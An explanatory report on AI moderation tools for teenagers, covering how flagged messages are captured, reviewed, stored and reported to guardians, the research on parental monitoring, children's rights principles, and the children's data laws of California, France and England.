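# Privacy and autonomy safeguards in AI moderation tools for teenagers

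## What these tools do and whose interests they affect

AI moderation tools for teenagers detect harmful content or conduct in what a teenager sees, writes or sends, then block the content, warn the teenager or alert an adult. They run inside chatbots and social platforms, in apps that parents buy, on accounts that schools issue, and occasionally on the phones of teenagers who choose to use them. Developers design them to detect bullying, sexual approaches, signs of self-harm and similar dangers, which requires examining a great deal of private writing that contains none of these. Most arguments about these tools are about how much of that examination the protection justifies and who gets to see the results.

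### The path of one flagged message

A hypothetical 15-year-old uses a messaging tool with 100,000 teenage users. One evening the teenager writes to a friend about weeks of insults from a group of classmates, repeats some of the insults, and says school has become unbearable.

The software first has to capture the text. If the operator's servers carry messages in readable form, the software can copy the text there, and the company then holds it. Under *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the service between them cannot read it and any check has to take place on a phone or computer. Running the check on the teenager's own device instead of a company's server is called *on-device analysis*. Some tools capture far more than one conversation. Bark's *#1 Parental Text Message Monitor App*, the product page of a US parental control app, lists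 texts, email, photos, videos and more than 30 apps and platforms. Capturing a conversation also captures the replies of the teenager's friend, who may never have heard of the tool.

People could not read all of these messages. If each of the 100,000 users sent 50 a day, reading them at ten seconds each would take about 1,700 eight-hour shifts daily. So a *classifier*, a model that assigns content to a category such as bullying, does the first sorting, and it makes mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it catches. If 100 messages report real bullying and it flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. A *false positive* is a harmless case that it flags. A crude classifier might also label the 15-year-old as the bully rather than the victim, because the message repeats the insults. Nobody else learns of the label while it stays on the phone, but on a server it becomes a new entry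 about the teenager in a company's records, whether or not it is true.

Some operators then have people review flagged messages. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, the public information page of a US school-monitoring company, describes one employee who reads the flagged item with its surrounding text and discards false positives, and a second who judges how severe and urgent the remaining cases are. Human review should spare some families a false alarm, but it also means two strangers may read the message before anyone who knows the teenager does.

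The tools also store flagged items. Bark says it keeps them for 15 days. Gaggle deletes material that shows no threat after 30 days but keeps incidents until the student leaves the district, the district ends its contract, or the district asks for a purge, so an incident at 15 can stay on file until graduation. *Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs, and a three-year-old incident may no longer serve one. Gaggle also describes all its student information as anonymised, but its records let an employee telephone a school about a particular student. *Anonymised data* can no longer be traced to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used, so the accurate term is *pseudonymised*, which means that codes replace the names but anyone with the right further information can still trace the record to a person.

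Next the tool may show the teenager a *warning*, a message on their own screen that might name the problem and offer a helpline. Nobody else needs to know it appeared. But a warning can exert *undue influence*, which means steering a teenager's choice through pressure, deception or exploitation of immaturity instead of through information they can weigh. A screen that frightened the 15-year-old into showing the whole conversation to an adult would be undue influence, even if showing it were a good idea.

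An *alert* is a message about the teenager that the tool sends to a *guardian* (a parent or other adult with legal responsibility for the teenager) or to another adult, such as a school counsellor. Operators differ greatly in what they include. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a guardian receives a brief description of the type of concern and never a transcript. Gaggle's staff email the school's emergency contacts about less urgent cases and phone them about immediate threats. If three attempts to reach them fail and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger, the staff ask the police for a wellness check, which by the company's count happens in about 0.41% of incidents. Depending on the tool, the same few lines of text could therefore stay between two friends on a phone or pass through two reviewers to a principal.

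### Four kinds of tool

Who installs the software, and who can switch it off, tells a teenager more about their position than the type of AI inside it.

Chatbots and social platforms also have safeguards. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. OpenAI places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. This is a form of *age assurance*, which means any method of establishing a user's age or age band, from asking the user to checking a document. Teenagers and guardians can also have *linked accounts*, which let the guardian manage settings or receive alerts. A guardian with a linked ChatGPT account can set hours when the teenager cannot use the chatbot, or turn off features such as voice and image generation, but cannot read conversations. Specially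 trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before OpenAI notifies the guardian. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, and the guardian is notified if the teenager does. Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) held explicit crisis conversations on more than a dozen newly linked accounts but received no alerts.

These built-in safeguards now reach a large share of American teenagers. In March 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67% had used an AI chatbot. The share was 71% among those aged 13 to 15 and 77% among those aged 16 and 17. When every form of AI is counted, including summaries in search results, 86% had used AI and 24% used it daily. Much of this use is personal. Of the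 children who used AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

Another census result supports both sides of the argument about oversight. Among chatbot users, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for someone their age. Only 33% of those children told a trusted adult, and 53% did not. People who favour alerts will conclude that adults miss most of these incidents unless software reports them, while people who favour privacy will answer that children already hold back from adults and would also stop confiding in a chatbot known to report on them. The census cannot settle this because it had no question about why the children kept quiet, and the group in question is only about 140 children.

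Parental control apps serve the interests of the guardian who buys them. Bark scans a child's accounts and devices and sends the guardian only the items it rates as potentially concerning. The company presents this as a privacy measure, and it does give the child more privacy than an app that copies every message to a parent. But Bark can also show the child's location in real time, so a teenager whose messages stay private may have no privacy about where they are. Bark also asks for a credit card at sign-up to satisfy the US children's privacy law, which requires *verifiable parental consent* for children under 13. This means consent obtained by a method reasonably designed to show that the person consenting is the child's parent.

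School monitoring software is sold to schools, not to teenagers or their guardians. Gaggle, which sells only to schools and districts, monitors what students write with school accounts in Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and the learning platform Canvas. Students will have trouble finding out exactly what is monitored, because the company's page lists web browsers among the things it does not monitor but elsewhere describes monitoring activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome. Gaggle tells parents that students should expect no privacy on school technology. In defence of the practice, it reports that its alerts in the 2020–21 school year helped save the lives of 1,408 students who were planning or attempting suicide. If even a small fraction of that figure is right, the benefit is very large. However, the figure is the company's own count, and there is no comparison group to show how many of those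 students would have found help another way.

Teenagers can also run a tool for themselves. Google Messages, a texting app for Android phones, blurs images that may contain nudity and warns the user before they view, send or forward one. The user can then read advice, block the sender, or go ahead. The analysis runs on the device, and Google doesn't receive the images or the results. The feature is on by default for teenagers, and those aged 13 to 17 can turn it off if their account is unsupervised. On a supervised account, only the guardian can turn it off, so the same software acts as a parental control.

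Teenagers using MOSafely, a research prototype, export their messages from platforms such as Instagram, upload them to a web dashboard, see which conversations its classifiers flag as sexual or as cyberbullying, and correct the labels they think are wrong. For *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"*, Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) showed a video of it to 33 online safety experts before any release to teenagers. The experts liked the control it gives young people, but they doubted that many teenagers would be motivated to use it and saw a privacy problem in the amount of personal data it needs. For cyberbullying, the classifiers' accuracy was 82% on single messages and 68% on whole conversations. MOSafely leaves every decision to the teenager, but it needs more data than Google's warning, which sends no data anywhere.

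### The interests in play

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) provides the usual terms for weighing these claims. It covers everyone under 18, unless national law sets adulthood earlier, and it binds states, not companies or parents. The United States, where the companies behind all the commercial products above are based, has signed but not ratified it. Its principles still shape children's policy in much of the world, and data-protection law makes several of them enforceable duties.

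Article 3 makes the *best interests* of the child a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. The phrase means more than safety, although people often treat the two as synonyms. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that oversees the Convention, explained how states should apply it to digital technology in *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*. The Committee wrote that anyone assessing a child's best interests should have regard for all the child's rights, including the right to seek information and to have their views given due weight. On that reading, an alert might fail the test if it made the 15-year-old safer tonight but unwilling to confide in anyone for the next two years.

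*Evolving capacities* is the Convention's term for a child's growing ability to understand and decide. Article 18 gives parents the primary responsibility for bringing up a child, and under Article 5 states are to respect their right and duty to guide the child in a way that fits those capacities. So the guardian of a 15-year-old has a claim to be involved, but a weaker one than the guardian of a nine-year-old. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adds that competence develops unevenly across areas of skill. A teenager may handle insults well but flattery from a stranger badly, and a setting based only on age doesn't account for that difference.

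Article 16 protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy, and it explicitly covers their correspondence. The Committee allows interference only if it is provided for by law, serves a legitimate purpose, keeps data to a minimum, is proportionate, and is designed to observe the child's best interests. The friend who received the 15-year-old's message has the same protection, which product pages for parents tend to leave out.

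Articles 13 and 17 give children a right to access information. This right matters most for blocking, since a filter built to stop sexual content can easily stop sexual health advice too. Children told the Committee that they valued searching online for help with such subjects. The Committee holds that content controls should only keep harmful material from reaching children and should not restrict their access to information.

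Article 19, by contrast, obliges states to protect children from physical and mental violence, abuse and exploitation, and is the best justification for scanning messages at all. A teenager who is being skilfully manipulated may not recognise the danger, so a rule that nobody may look until the teenager asks for help would leave those who most need help unprotected. But Article 19 also covers abuse by parents, and an alert to an abusive guardian gives the teenager's private words to the person abusing them.

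OpenAI had described teenage safety, freedom and privacy as values in tension. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025), a former head of youth policy at Meta, calls this framing not entirely wrong but thinks it hides designs that serve both safety and privacy, such as estimating age on the device. Google's image warning fits that argument well. The 15-year-old's message fits it less well, because if an adult should step in, some adult has to be told something.

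The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that nobody should place children under digital surveillance routinely, indiscriminately or without their knowledge, and that anyone who monitors them should consider the least intrusive means of achieving the purpose. In commercial, educational and care settings, there should also be a right to object. Software that scans everything a student writes on a school account seems routine and indiscriminate, even if students are told about it. The Committee uses softer language for parents, saying their monitoring should be proportionate and in accordance with the child's evolving capacities. This does not forbid a guardian to install an app like Bark, but it gives a 15-year-old good grounds to ask for less monitoring than a younger sibling gets.

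The Committee also warns that careless safety monitoring may prevent a child from reaching a helpline or searching for sensitive information. It wants online counselling services for children exempt from any parental consent requirement, and it notes that privacy may be vital where parents pose a threat. The operator of the messaging tool with 100,000 teenage users therefore cannot treat telling the guardian as the safe default. In some of those families it will be the most dangerous option, and the operator will usually not know which ones.

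## Deciding how much oversight a teenager should have

Developers first need to decide who sees what the classifier finds. A moderation tool can let a guardian read the teenager's messages, alert the guardian only to flagged items, or show the results only to the teenager. This choice determines what data the tool has to collect and whose agreement it needs.

In the case of the 15-year-old who wrote to a friend about weeks of insults, a parent with full access could read the whole exchange, including the friend's replies. A parent who receives only alerts would hear nothing unless the classifier flagged the exchange. If the tool reported only to the teenager, the 15-year-old would see a label on the conversation and decide whether to tell anyone.

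### When a guardian can read everything

The best argument for close supervision is that a parent has context the software lacks. A parent may know, for example, that a classmate sending insults was the teenager's best friend until last month, and so read the messages differently. A parent who reads the messages can catch problems the classifier misses and step in when a teenager doesn't realise that someone is manipulating them. Waiting for the teenager to speak up is a poor substitute if, as in the Common Sense Media census, only a third of the children who had a bad experience with a chatbot told a trusted adult.

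Some evidence suggests that parental control software protects teenagers. *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2009 study by Ybarra and colleagues in which such software on a home computer cut the odds of a teenager encountering unwanted sexual material by 65%. It also cites a 2008 study by Livingstone and Helsper, which found that technical restrictions had no significant effect on exposure to explicit content or on risky contact with strangers. Both studies date from the era of the home computer. Blocking sexual material also differs from copying a teenager's conversations, so even the favourable result is little evidence of whether reading messages protects teenagers.

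In April and May 2016, Wisniewski and colleagues installed 75 Android apps for teenage online safety and recorded 382 instances of safety features. Of these, 89% supported parental control, almost all of it monitoring or restriction, and 11% helped teenagers manage their own behaviour. Only one app let a teenager negotiate with a parent, by asking for access to an app or for more time. Apps that monitored something nearly always gave the parent the full detail, such as the text of each message, and summary-only versions of any feature appeared in at most 3% of apps. The sample left out apps that required card details for a trial, so it may not represent the paid products of the day. *Protection or punishment?* (2021), a later survey of app features, found that monitoring and restriction had generally become more common since 2016, though some apps now also sent children reports on their own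 phone use.

Most children who reviewed these apps disliked them. *Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018) examined 736 reviews written by children, covering 37 apps, from a set of 29,272 downloaded from Google's app store. 76% of the children's reviews gave one star. Their average rating was 1.79 out of 5, against 3.66 for the remaining reviews, which presumably came from parents. Among the low-rated reviews, 35% complained that the app was too restrictive, 23% that it invaded their privacy, and 14% that their parents should have talked to them instead. One child couldn't open a homework website, and another wrote that they and their father had grown apart since he installed the app.

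The minority who liked the apps gave reasons that supporters of supervision would recognise. Some said an app had helped them put the phone down, and one said they would not be allowed a tablet without it.

People with strong feelings are the most likely to post reviews, so the 76% figure is not an estimate of how many monitored teenagers object. A single screen-time app accounted for 29% of the children's reviews, which may be why children complained more about blocking and time limits than about having their messages read. Teenagers can also resent a measure that protects them. Children's bad reviews of TeenSafe Child show only that the children noticed the app, although its maker told buyers the reviews were proof that it worked.

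### What the monitoring studies can show

It is harder to tell whether monitoring makes teenagers safer than whether they like it. *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018), by Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, surveyed 215 American parents and their children aged 13 to 17. The teenagers rated on a five-point scale how often they had experienced harassment, sexual solicitation, breaches of their personal information or explicit content online. Each one-point increase was associated with twice the odds that the parent used monitoring software on the teenager's phone.

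The survey doesn't show that the software does harm, because the harm may have come first. A parent who learns that someone has harassed their child has an obvious reason to install an app, and the researchers had predicted that teenagers with past trouble online would be more likely to have monitoring parents. Conflict at home could also lead both to monitoring and to trouble online. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't separate these explanations. It also counted parents as users whether they used the software "rarely" or all the time.

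In the same survey, teenagers whose parents reported more strictness and supervision in general reported less victimisation online, and the teenagers of neglectful parents reported the most. But low respect for the teenager's autonomy was associated with more victimisation and more trouble with peers. Teenagers did best on these measures when their parents were involved and fairly strict but left them room to make decisions. These are also correlations, so they can't show that changing parenting style would produce the same result.

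Psychologists were arguing about parental monitoring long before teenagers had phones. Through the 1990s, many studies reported that adolescents whose parents monitored them were less delinquent. But Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, explain that most of those studies never measured monitoring. Researchers asked how much parents knew about their children's friends and whereabouts, and assumed that parents who knew a lot had monitored them.

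In 2000 the psychologists Stattin and Kerr studied 14-year-olds in Sweden. They separately measured how often parents asked questions (*solicitation*), how far parents required teenagers to account for their time (*control*), and how much teenagers told their parents (*disclosure*). When they considered these together, only disclosure was reliably related to how much the teenagers broke rules. Later studies in the United States, Chile and the Philippines also found that parents knew what their children chose to tell them, and that parents who tried to monitor did not always learn much.

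Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one item in the original disclosure measure asked about willingness, so the measure may have counted answers that parents extracted as well as information that teenagers chose to share.

Studies that follow families over time have since produced a mixed picture:

- In Sweden, *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* reports that disclosure was the strongest predictor of what parents knew. Parents' rules helped prevent crime. Their questions gave no similar protection and could make things worse, especially for adventurous teenagers and those who got on badly with their parents.
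- *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* compared families with themselves at different times and found the opposite of a backlash. When parents asked more, teenagers told them more, and the reverse also held.
- *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, which covered several countries, found that questions and disclosure went together at any one time. But questions did not predict later disclosure once the researchers accounted for earlier disclosure and other parenting practices.
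- Laird and colleagues, whose 2010 study Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, found that mothers' questions went with falling delinquency among young American adolescents who had a lot of unsupervised time or who doubted their parents' authority.

Following people over time shows which change came first, and comparing each family with itself at different times accounts for lasting differences between families. Neither method rules out the effect of something else that changed at the same time, such as a new group of friends. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly assign some families to monitor their teenagers and others not to, which none of these studies did.

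*Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* directly challenges the line of research that Stattin and Kerr began. It argues that the field moved from studying what parents do to studying what they know based on an assumption that has no theoretical or empirical support. Deterrence is one reason to take the challenge seriously, because a teenager who expects a parent to look may behave differently even if the parent finds nothing.

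It is uncertain how much of this applies to software, because the usual questionnaire is about conversation. For example, *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* used an item in 12 cultural groups about how often parents ask what happened in the teenager's free time. Unlike a parent who asks, an app that copies messages doesn't depend on the teenager's answers, so the finding that parents learn little by asking is weak evidence against apps that read everything. However, a teenager who feels watched by an app may still stop volunteering things, and the parent would then no longer hear about anything that was never in the messages.

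Nobody has good evidence that reading all of a 15-year-old's messages makes them safer or less safe, but it certainly reduces their privacy and their friends' privacy. That is a reason to reserve full access for particular dangers and limited periods rather than make it a tool's default setting.

### When a guardian receives only alerts

Alerts are meant to tell the guardian only what might need an adult's attention. The parent of the 15-year-old could learn about the bullying without learning whom the teenager has a crush on. Alerts also spare parents from reading every message a teenager sends, which hardly anyone has time to do. An alert can also start a conversation that the teenager wanted but was too embarrassed to begin, as a 17-year-old told the researchers who tested an app called Circle of Trust.

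In *Circle of Trust* (2020), Ghosh, Hughes and Wisniewski describe an app of the same name that bases a parent's access to a child's messages on who the child is talking to. Every contact starts outside the circle, where the parent can read all messages. Either the parent or the child can propose moving a contact inside. Once a contact is inside, the parent sees only flagged messages and images from that contact, along with summaries such as message counts and the general tone. The researchers asked 17 parent-child pairs, with children aged 9 to 17, to try both Circle of Trust and a conventional app that sent the parent every text, and alternated which app came first.

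Parents and children both preferred Circle of Trust to the conventional app and said they would be more willing to use it. On a scale where higher numbers meant a greater invasion of privacy, children rated the conventional app 3.65 and Circle of Trust 2.45 on average, while parents rated them 3.82 and 2.52. Many of the children said they would be uncomfortable texting if a parent could read everything, and some indicated they would switch to another messaging platform. Some parents of younger children disagreed. The mother of a 10-year-old said privacy wasn't important at that age because her daughter could not yet tell good from bad.

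Neither group saw a significant difference in how well the two apps would handle online risks. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose a sample size that could detect only large effects, so they could have missed a moderate loss of safety. They also asked for opinions after a short trial of an app they had designed themselves. Only eight pairs went on to install it on their own phones, for a guided exercise of about two hours, and nobody measured whether it kept a child safer.

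Alerts also depend on what the classifier can detect. Circle of Trust looked for profanity in text and for explicit or suggestive images. Someone who won a teenager's confidence with polite messages could enter the circle without ever triggering a flag, while the 15-year-old who repeated the bullies' insults would probably trigger one. Developers who choose alerts therefore have to explain to guardians that a teenager may be at risk even when no alert arrives. They also have to decide separately how much an alert should disclose.

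Making oversight mutual is another way to soften it. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) describes Co-oPS, an app by Akter and colleagues that lets parents and teenagers review each other's installed apps and privacy permissions. In a laboratory study with 19 parent-teenager pairs, the teenagers showed little interest in their parents' privacy and security. This suggests that teenagers would seldom use the ability to review their parents' apps, though they may value having it as a sign of respect.

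### When only the teenager sees the results

Teenagers will soon have to judge risky messages without a parent's help, and a tool that reports only to them lets them practise. Pamela Wisniewski, who worked on most of the app studies above, sees a contradiction in the usual approach. *A New Approach to Internet Safety Apps* (Cameron, 2018) quotes her as saying that adults tell teenagers to guard their privacy and then take it away "for the sake of their online safety". Reporting only to the teenager also limits the harm from false positives, which are a small annoyance when only the teenager sees them, but can start a family argument about something that never happened when they appear in an alert to a parent.

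The fullest attempt at such a tool is MOSafely, a research prototype that Ma and colleagues showed to 33 online safety experts. Its developers first worked with 20 adolescents, which led them to require that it report risks openly and not serve as surveillance. They then consulted a board of seven teenagers aged 15 to 17 for more than a year.

After a teenager uploads their exported data, MOSafely's classifiers label messages, images and whole conversations. Another classifier predicts whether the other person is a stranger, a friend, a partner or a family member, since the same words can mean different things depending on who sends them. The dashboard shows totals for each kind of risk. Teenagers can correct a label and add an explanation, and the developers use these corrections to refine the classifiers.

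Ma and colleagues report these results for the classifiers:

| What the classifier labels | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content in a message | 87% | 87% |
| Cyberbullying in a message | 82% | 82% |
| Risky images | 60% | 89% |
| Sexual content in a conversation | 89% | 90% |
| Cyberbullying in a conversation | 68% | 63% |
| Type of relationship | 80% | 89% |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. It can flatter a classifier when real cases are rare. If 5 conversations in 100 involve bullying, software that never flags anything is 95% accurate and useless. The *F1 score* deals with this by combining sensitivity with *precision*, the share of flagged items that are real cases:

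F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

A classifier would have an F1 score of 63% for bullying conversations if, for example, it missed 37% of the real cases and 37% of its flags were false positives. This is the weakest F1 score in the table, and it matters a lot because bullying often builds up over weeks of messages that each look minor. The two figures for images can't both come from the same yes-or-no test. With 60% accuracy, 40 labels in 100 are wrong, and even if the other 60 were all correct detections, the F1 score could not exceed 75%.

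The researchers interviewed the experts between November 2023 and April 2024 and published the study in 2026. Ten were academic researchers, 11 were practitioners such as teachers and therapists, and 12 worked in industry. The video they watched showed invented data, and the published analysis covers the 15 to 30 minutes each expert spent discussing it. No teenager judged MOSafely in this study, so the experts' comments on how teenagers would react are informed predictions. The researchers plan to test these with teenagers next.

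Ma and colleagues sort the experts' concerns into five tensions. One is between objective definitions of risk and teenagers' actual situations. An exaggerated phrase can sound like a crisis to an adult but be ordinary slang between friends, which is a good reason to let teenagers correct the tool's labels. But one business owner worried that a teenager might relabel real bullying as a friend's teasing. Since corrections also refine the classifiers, enough of these could train the software to miss bullying in other people's messages. The researchers propose that the tool ask about ambiguous cases and treat the teenager's interpretation as the truth. This seems right for slang but much less safe for manipulation, where the other person has been trying to shape that interpretation.

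Another tension is between informing teenagers and helping them. A participant from law enforcement asked what the next step was after the tool found a risk, and the dashboard did not provide a good one. Ma and colleagues suggest graded support, from a prompt to reflect on a minor problem to a direct link to a crisis line for a severe one. Teenagers would choose in advance how much help they want.

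The experts also saw a conflict between giving teenagers control of the tool and teenagers' low motivation to use it. Exporting and uploading data is tedious, and a school administrator expected teenagers' fear of looking like geeks to outweigh any reward. One researcher thought parents would be more motivated and might require their teenagers to use the tool before joining social media. More teenagers would then use it, but a parent who can insist on the upload can probably also insist on seeing the results, which would leave the teenager without real control of the tool.

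The tool's need for data conflicts with privacy. A youth advocate thought the teenagers in the most danger might be the least ready to share their messages. The same file also contains messages from the teenager's friends, who have not agreed to share them. Ma and colleagues recommend analysing only the message segments the tool needs and deleting them afterwards. This would be a real improvement, but it is hard to combine with a classifier that needs whole conversations to recognise bullying.

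The last tension is between keeping the tool independent and funding it. The experts trusted a nonprofit most to run such a tool, but nonprofits struggle to fund one. Teenagers won't pay, and if parents or well-funded schools do, the data will come mostly from affluent families. Ma and colleagues propose requiring platforms to pay for independent tools without controlling them, which would need a regulator willing to enforce it.

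With a teenager-run tool like MOSafely, the 15-year-old would have to suspect a problem, export the data, read the results and decide to act, at a time when school already feels unbearable. Some teenagers will manage this, but for the others, a private tool needs at least an easy way to bring in an adult of their choice.

### Loosening oversight between 13 and 17

Most families give a 17-year-old more freedom than a 13-year-old, and the principle of evolving capacities supports them, but two studies don't support a simple rule of starting strict and then relaxing. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a 2009 study by Keijsers and colleagues in which Dutch parents relaxed their control as their children went from 13 to 16, while delinquency rose and the teenagers told their parents less. Relaxing control may have contributed to the delinquency, or parents may have found control harder to keep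 up as delinquency grew. In a Swedish study of friendships, parents' monitoring rules were associated with choosing less delinquent friends among older adolescents but more delinquent friends among younger ones.

Subject matter may be a better guide than age alone. Smetana and colleagues, as summarised by Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, found that American parents and adolescents often disagree about what parents should regulate, and that adolescents could resist monitoring of matters they considered personal. Teenagers in other studies said they would tell their parents about things they felt were their parents' business. A tool could therefore stop showing guardians content about friendships and romance early, but continue showing them threats and sexual approaches by adults until much later.

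One workable schedule would begin at 13 with alerts about serious categories of harm and joint approval of new contacts. At 15, new contacts would no longer need joint approval, and only signs of grave danger would trigger an alert. At 17, the results would go to the teenager, who would choose which adult, if any, should receive alerts. The ages are a judgement, and none of the studies above tested a schedule like this.

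The steps that reduce oversight should happen automatically, on dates both sides know from the start, because a parent who has to remember to loosen a setting may never do it. But a birthday doesn't make anyone more competent, and an automatic step could remove oversight in the middle of a crisis, so a guardian should be able to delay a step for a few months by giving the teenager a reason. The same mechanism could allow full access to messages for a short time after a specific incident, such as an adult stranger pressing a 14-year-old to meet, provided the teenager knows about the access and when it will end. People who favour close supervision would get it when there is most reason for it, without the teenager having to live with it for five years.

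### Teenagers whose home is unsafe

Every arrangement that involves a guardian assumes that the guardian will help. For *A Stakeholders' Analysis of the Sociotechnical Approaches for Protecting Youth Online*, Caddle, Park and Wisniewski (2024) interviewed 38 developers, entrepreneurs, clinicians, educators and researchers in June and July 2021. They found that the main difficulty in these professionals' work was the conflict between privacy and protection. Clinicians and educators worried that consent to monitoring often comes from parents rather than from the teenagers themselves. Caddle and colleagues also note that the teenagers most vulnerable online, such as those in foster care, often have no parent who can take an active part in their safety.

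For a teenager in care, an alert may not reach anyone who will act on it. An abusive guardian may use even a correct alert about bullying as a pretext to punish the teenager or take the phone away. Reporting only to the teenager is safer in these homes, but a guardian who controls the phone can still demand to see the screen. A tool that keeps no history of its results limits what the guardian will find.

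These teenagers also need a way to reach a different adult, such as a relative, a school counsellor or a social worker. The tool shouldn't make them declare their home unsafe first, because many won't dare to, and the declaration would be dangerous if a guardian found it. It is better to offer every teenager the choice when they set up the tool or agree to linked accounts, so that choosing another adult doesn't reveal that their home is unsafe.

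If teenagers can choose who receives alerts about their messages, one who is being manipulated by an adult might choose that adult. Limiting the choice to people whose role can be checked, such as school counsellors, would reduce this risk, but it would also exclude the aunt or older cousin whom some teenagers trust most. A developer could allow both groups but never send an alert to anyone who takes part in the flagged conversation. This rule should also apply to guardians, since a parent may be the one sending threats.

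## Which children's data rules apply and what they require

Children's data laws govern who may see a teenager's messages, how long a company may keep them, and whether a parent must agree first. Most of these laws apply based on the user's location rather than the company's. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, applies to a company in Texas that offers a service to people in France. A developer therefore first checks where the teenager lives, then the teenager's age and the kind of service. A chatbot, a public platform and a private messaging tool can fall under different laws even if they run the same classifier.

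The table applies this to the bullied 15-year-old.

| | California | France | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent must consent below age | 13 | 15, if the tool relies on consent | 13, if the tool relies on consent |
| General data law | California Consumer Privacy Act | GDPR | UK GDPR |
| Added rules for private messaging | State wiretap law | ePrivacy Directive | Children's Code |
| Added rules for chatbots | SB 243, then SB 1119 from 2027 | None specific to children in the GDPR | Children's Code |
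| Added rules for public platforms | AB 1709, signed in September 2026 | Digital Services Act | Children's Code, Online Safety Act |

The 15-year-old can generally use the messaging tool without a parent's consent in all three places. A 14-year-old in France could not give consent alone, and neither could a 15-year-old in Germany or Ireland, where the minimum age is 16.

### The US federal rule stops at 13

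The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services directed to children under 13 and general-audience services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. Operators must explain their data practices to parents and, with a few exceptions, obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting a child's personal data. Parents can also ask to see the data and have the company delete it. The parent of a 12-year-old could therefore ask for stored messages even if a moderation tool is designed to send guardians only alerts.

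The FTC's amended COPPA rule took effect on 23 June 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Four of the changes matter for moderation tools:

- Personal data now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints and facial templates. A tool that recognises a child's face in photos or their voice in calls is therefore collecting personal data even if it never stores a name.
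- Companies need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. A company could send messages to an outside classifier that the tool needs in order to work, but would need another consent before letting the classifier's maker train on them.
- Companies must have a written retention policy that gives the purpose of collection, the business need for keeping the data and a date for deleting it. They may not keep children's data indefinitely.
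- They must also have a written security programme, name someone to run it, and assess the risks at least once a year.

COPPA does not apply to users who are 13 or older, and there is no general federal privacy law for teenagers. The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices affecting users of any age, such as a false promise to delete messages. COPPA therefore matters to a tool for teenagers mainly when younger children use it. Common Sense Media found that OpenAI addresses COPPA only by stating that ChatGPT is not intended for children under 13. In the same tests, ChatGPT acknowledged in conversation that the user of an account registered as an adult's was 13, but never moved the account to the teenage version. If a user said they were 12, the FTC could argue that the company then had actual knowledge of their age, and the company could reply that no employee had read the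 message.

States have filled part of the gap in different ways. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, requires companies to get informed consent from teenagers themselves before using their data for anything not strictly necessary. California gives some decisions to the teenager and others to the parent.

### California's rules for teenagers

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. Without permission, they cannot sell or share the data of anyone they know is under 16. Teenagers aged 13 to 15 can give this permission themselves, while a parent decides for younger children, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The 15-year-old could therefore allow a messaging company to sell their data without a parent's agreement.

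A company can often avoid this rule by not knowing how old its users are. That will become harder on 1 January 2027, when the state's Digital Age Assurance Act starts requiring operating systems to collect an age at account setup and pass an age band to apps. The law treats a developer who receives the age band as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis from the US law firm ZwillGen. One band covers ages 13 to 15, so a messaging app that receives it will know that the 15-year-old is under 16. People with existing accounts must be able to add their age band by 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Miller Nash.

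**The chatbot law now in force.** California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers *companion chatbots*, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Customer service bots and some video game characters are exempt. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, Eichen and Leong expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots. The law does not cover software that only checks messages between two people.

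California requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that people can sue for damages of at least $1,000.

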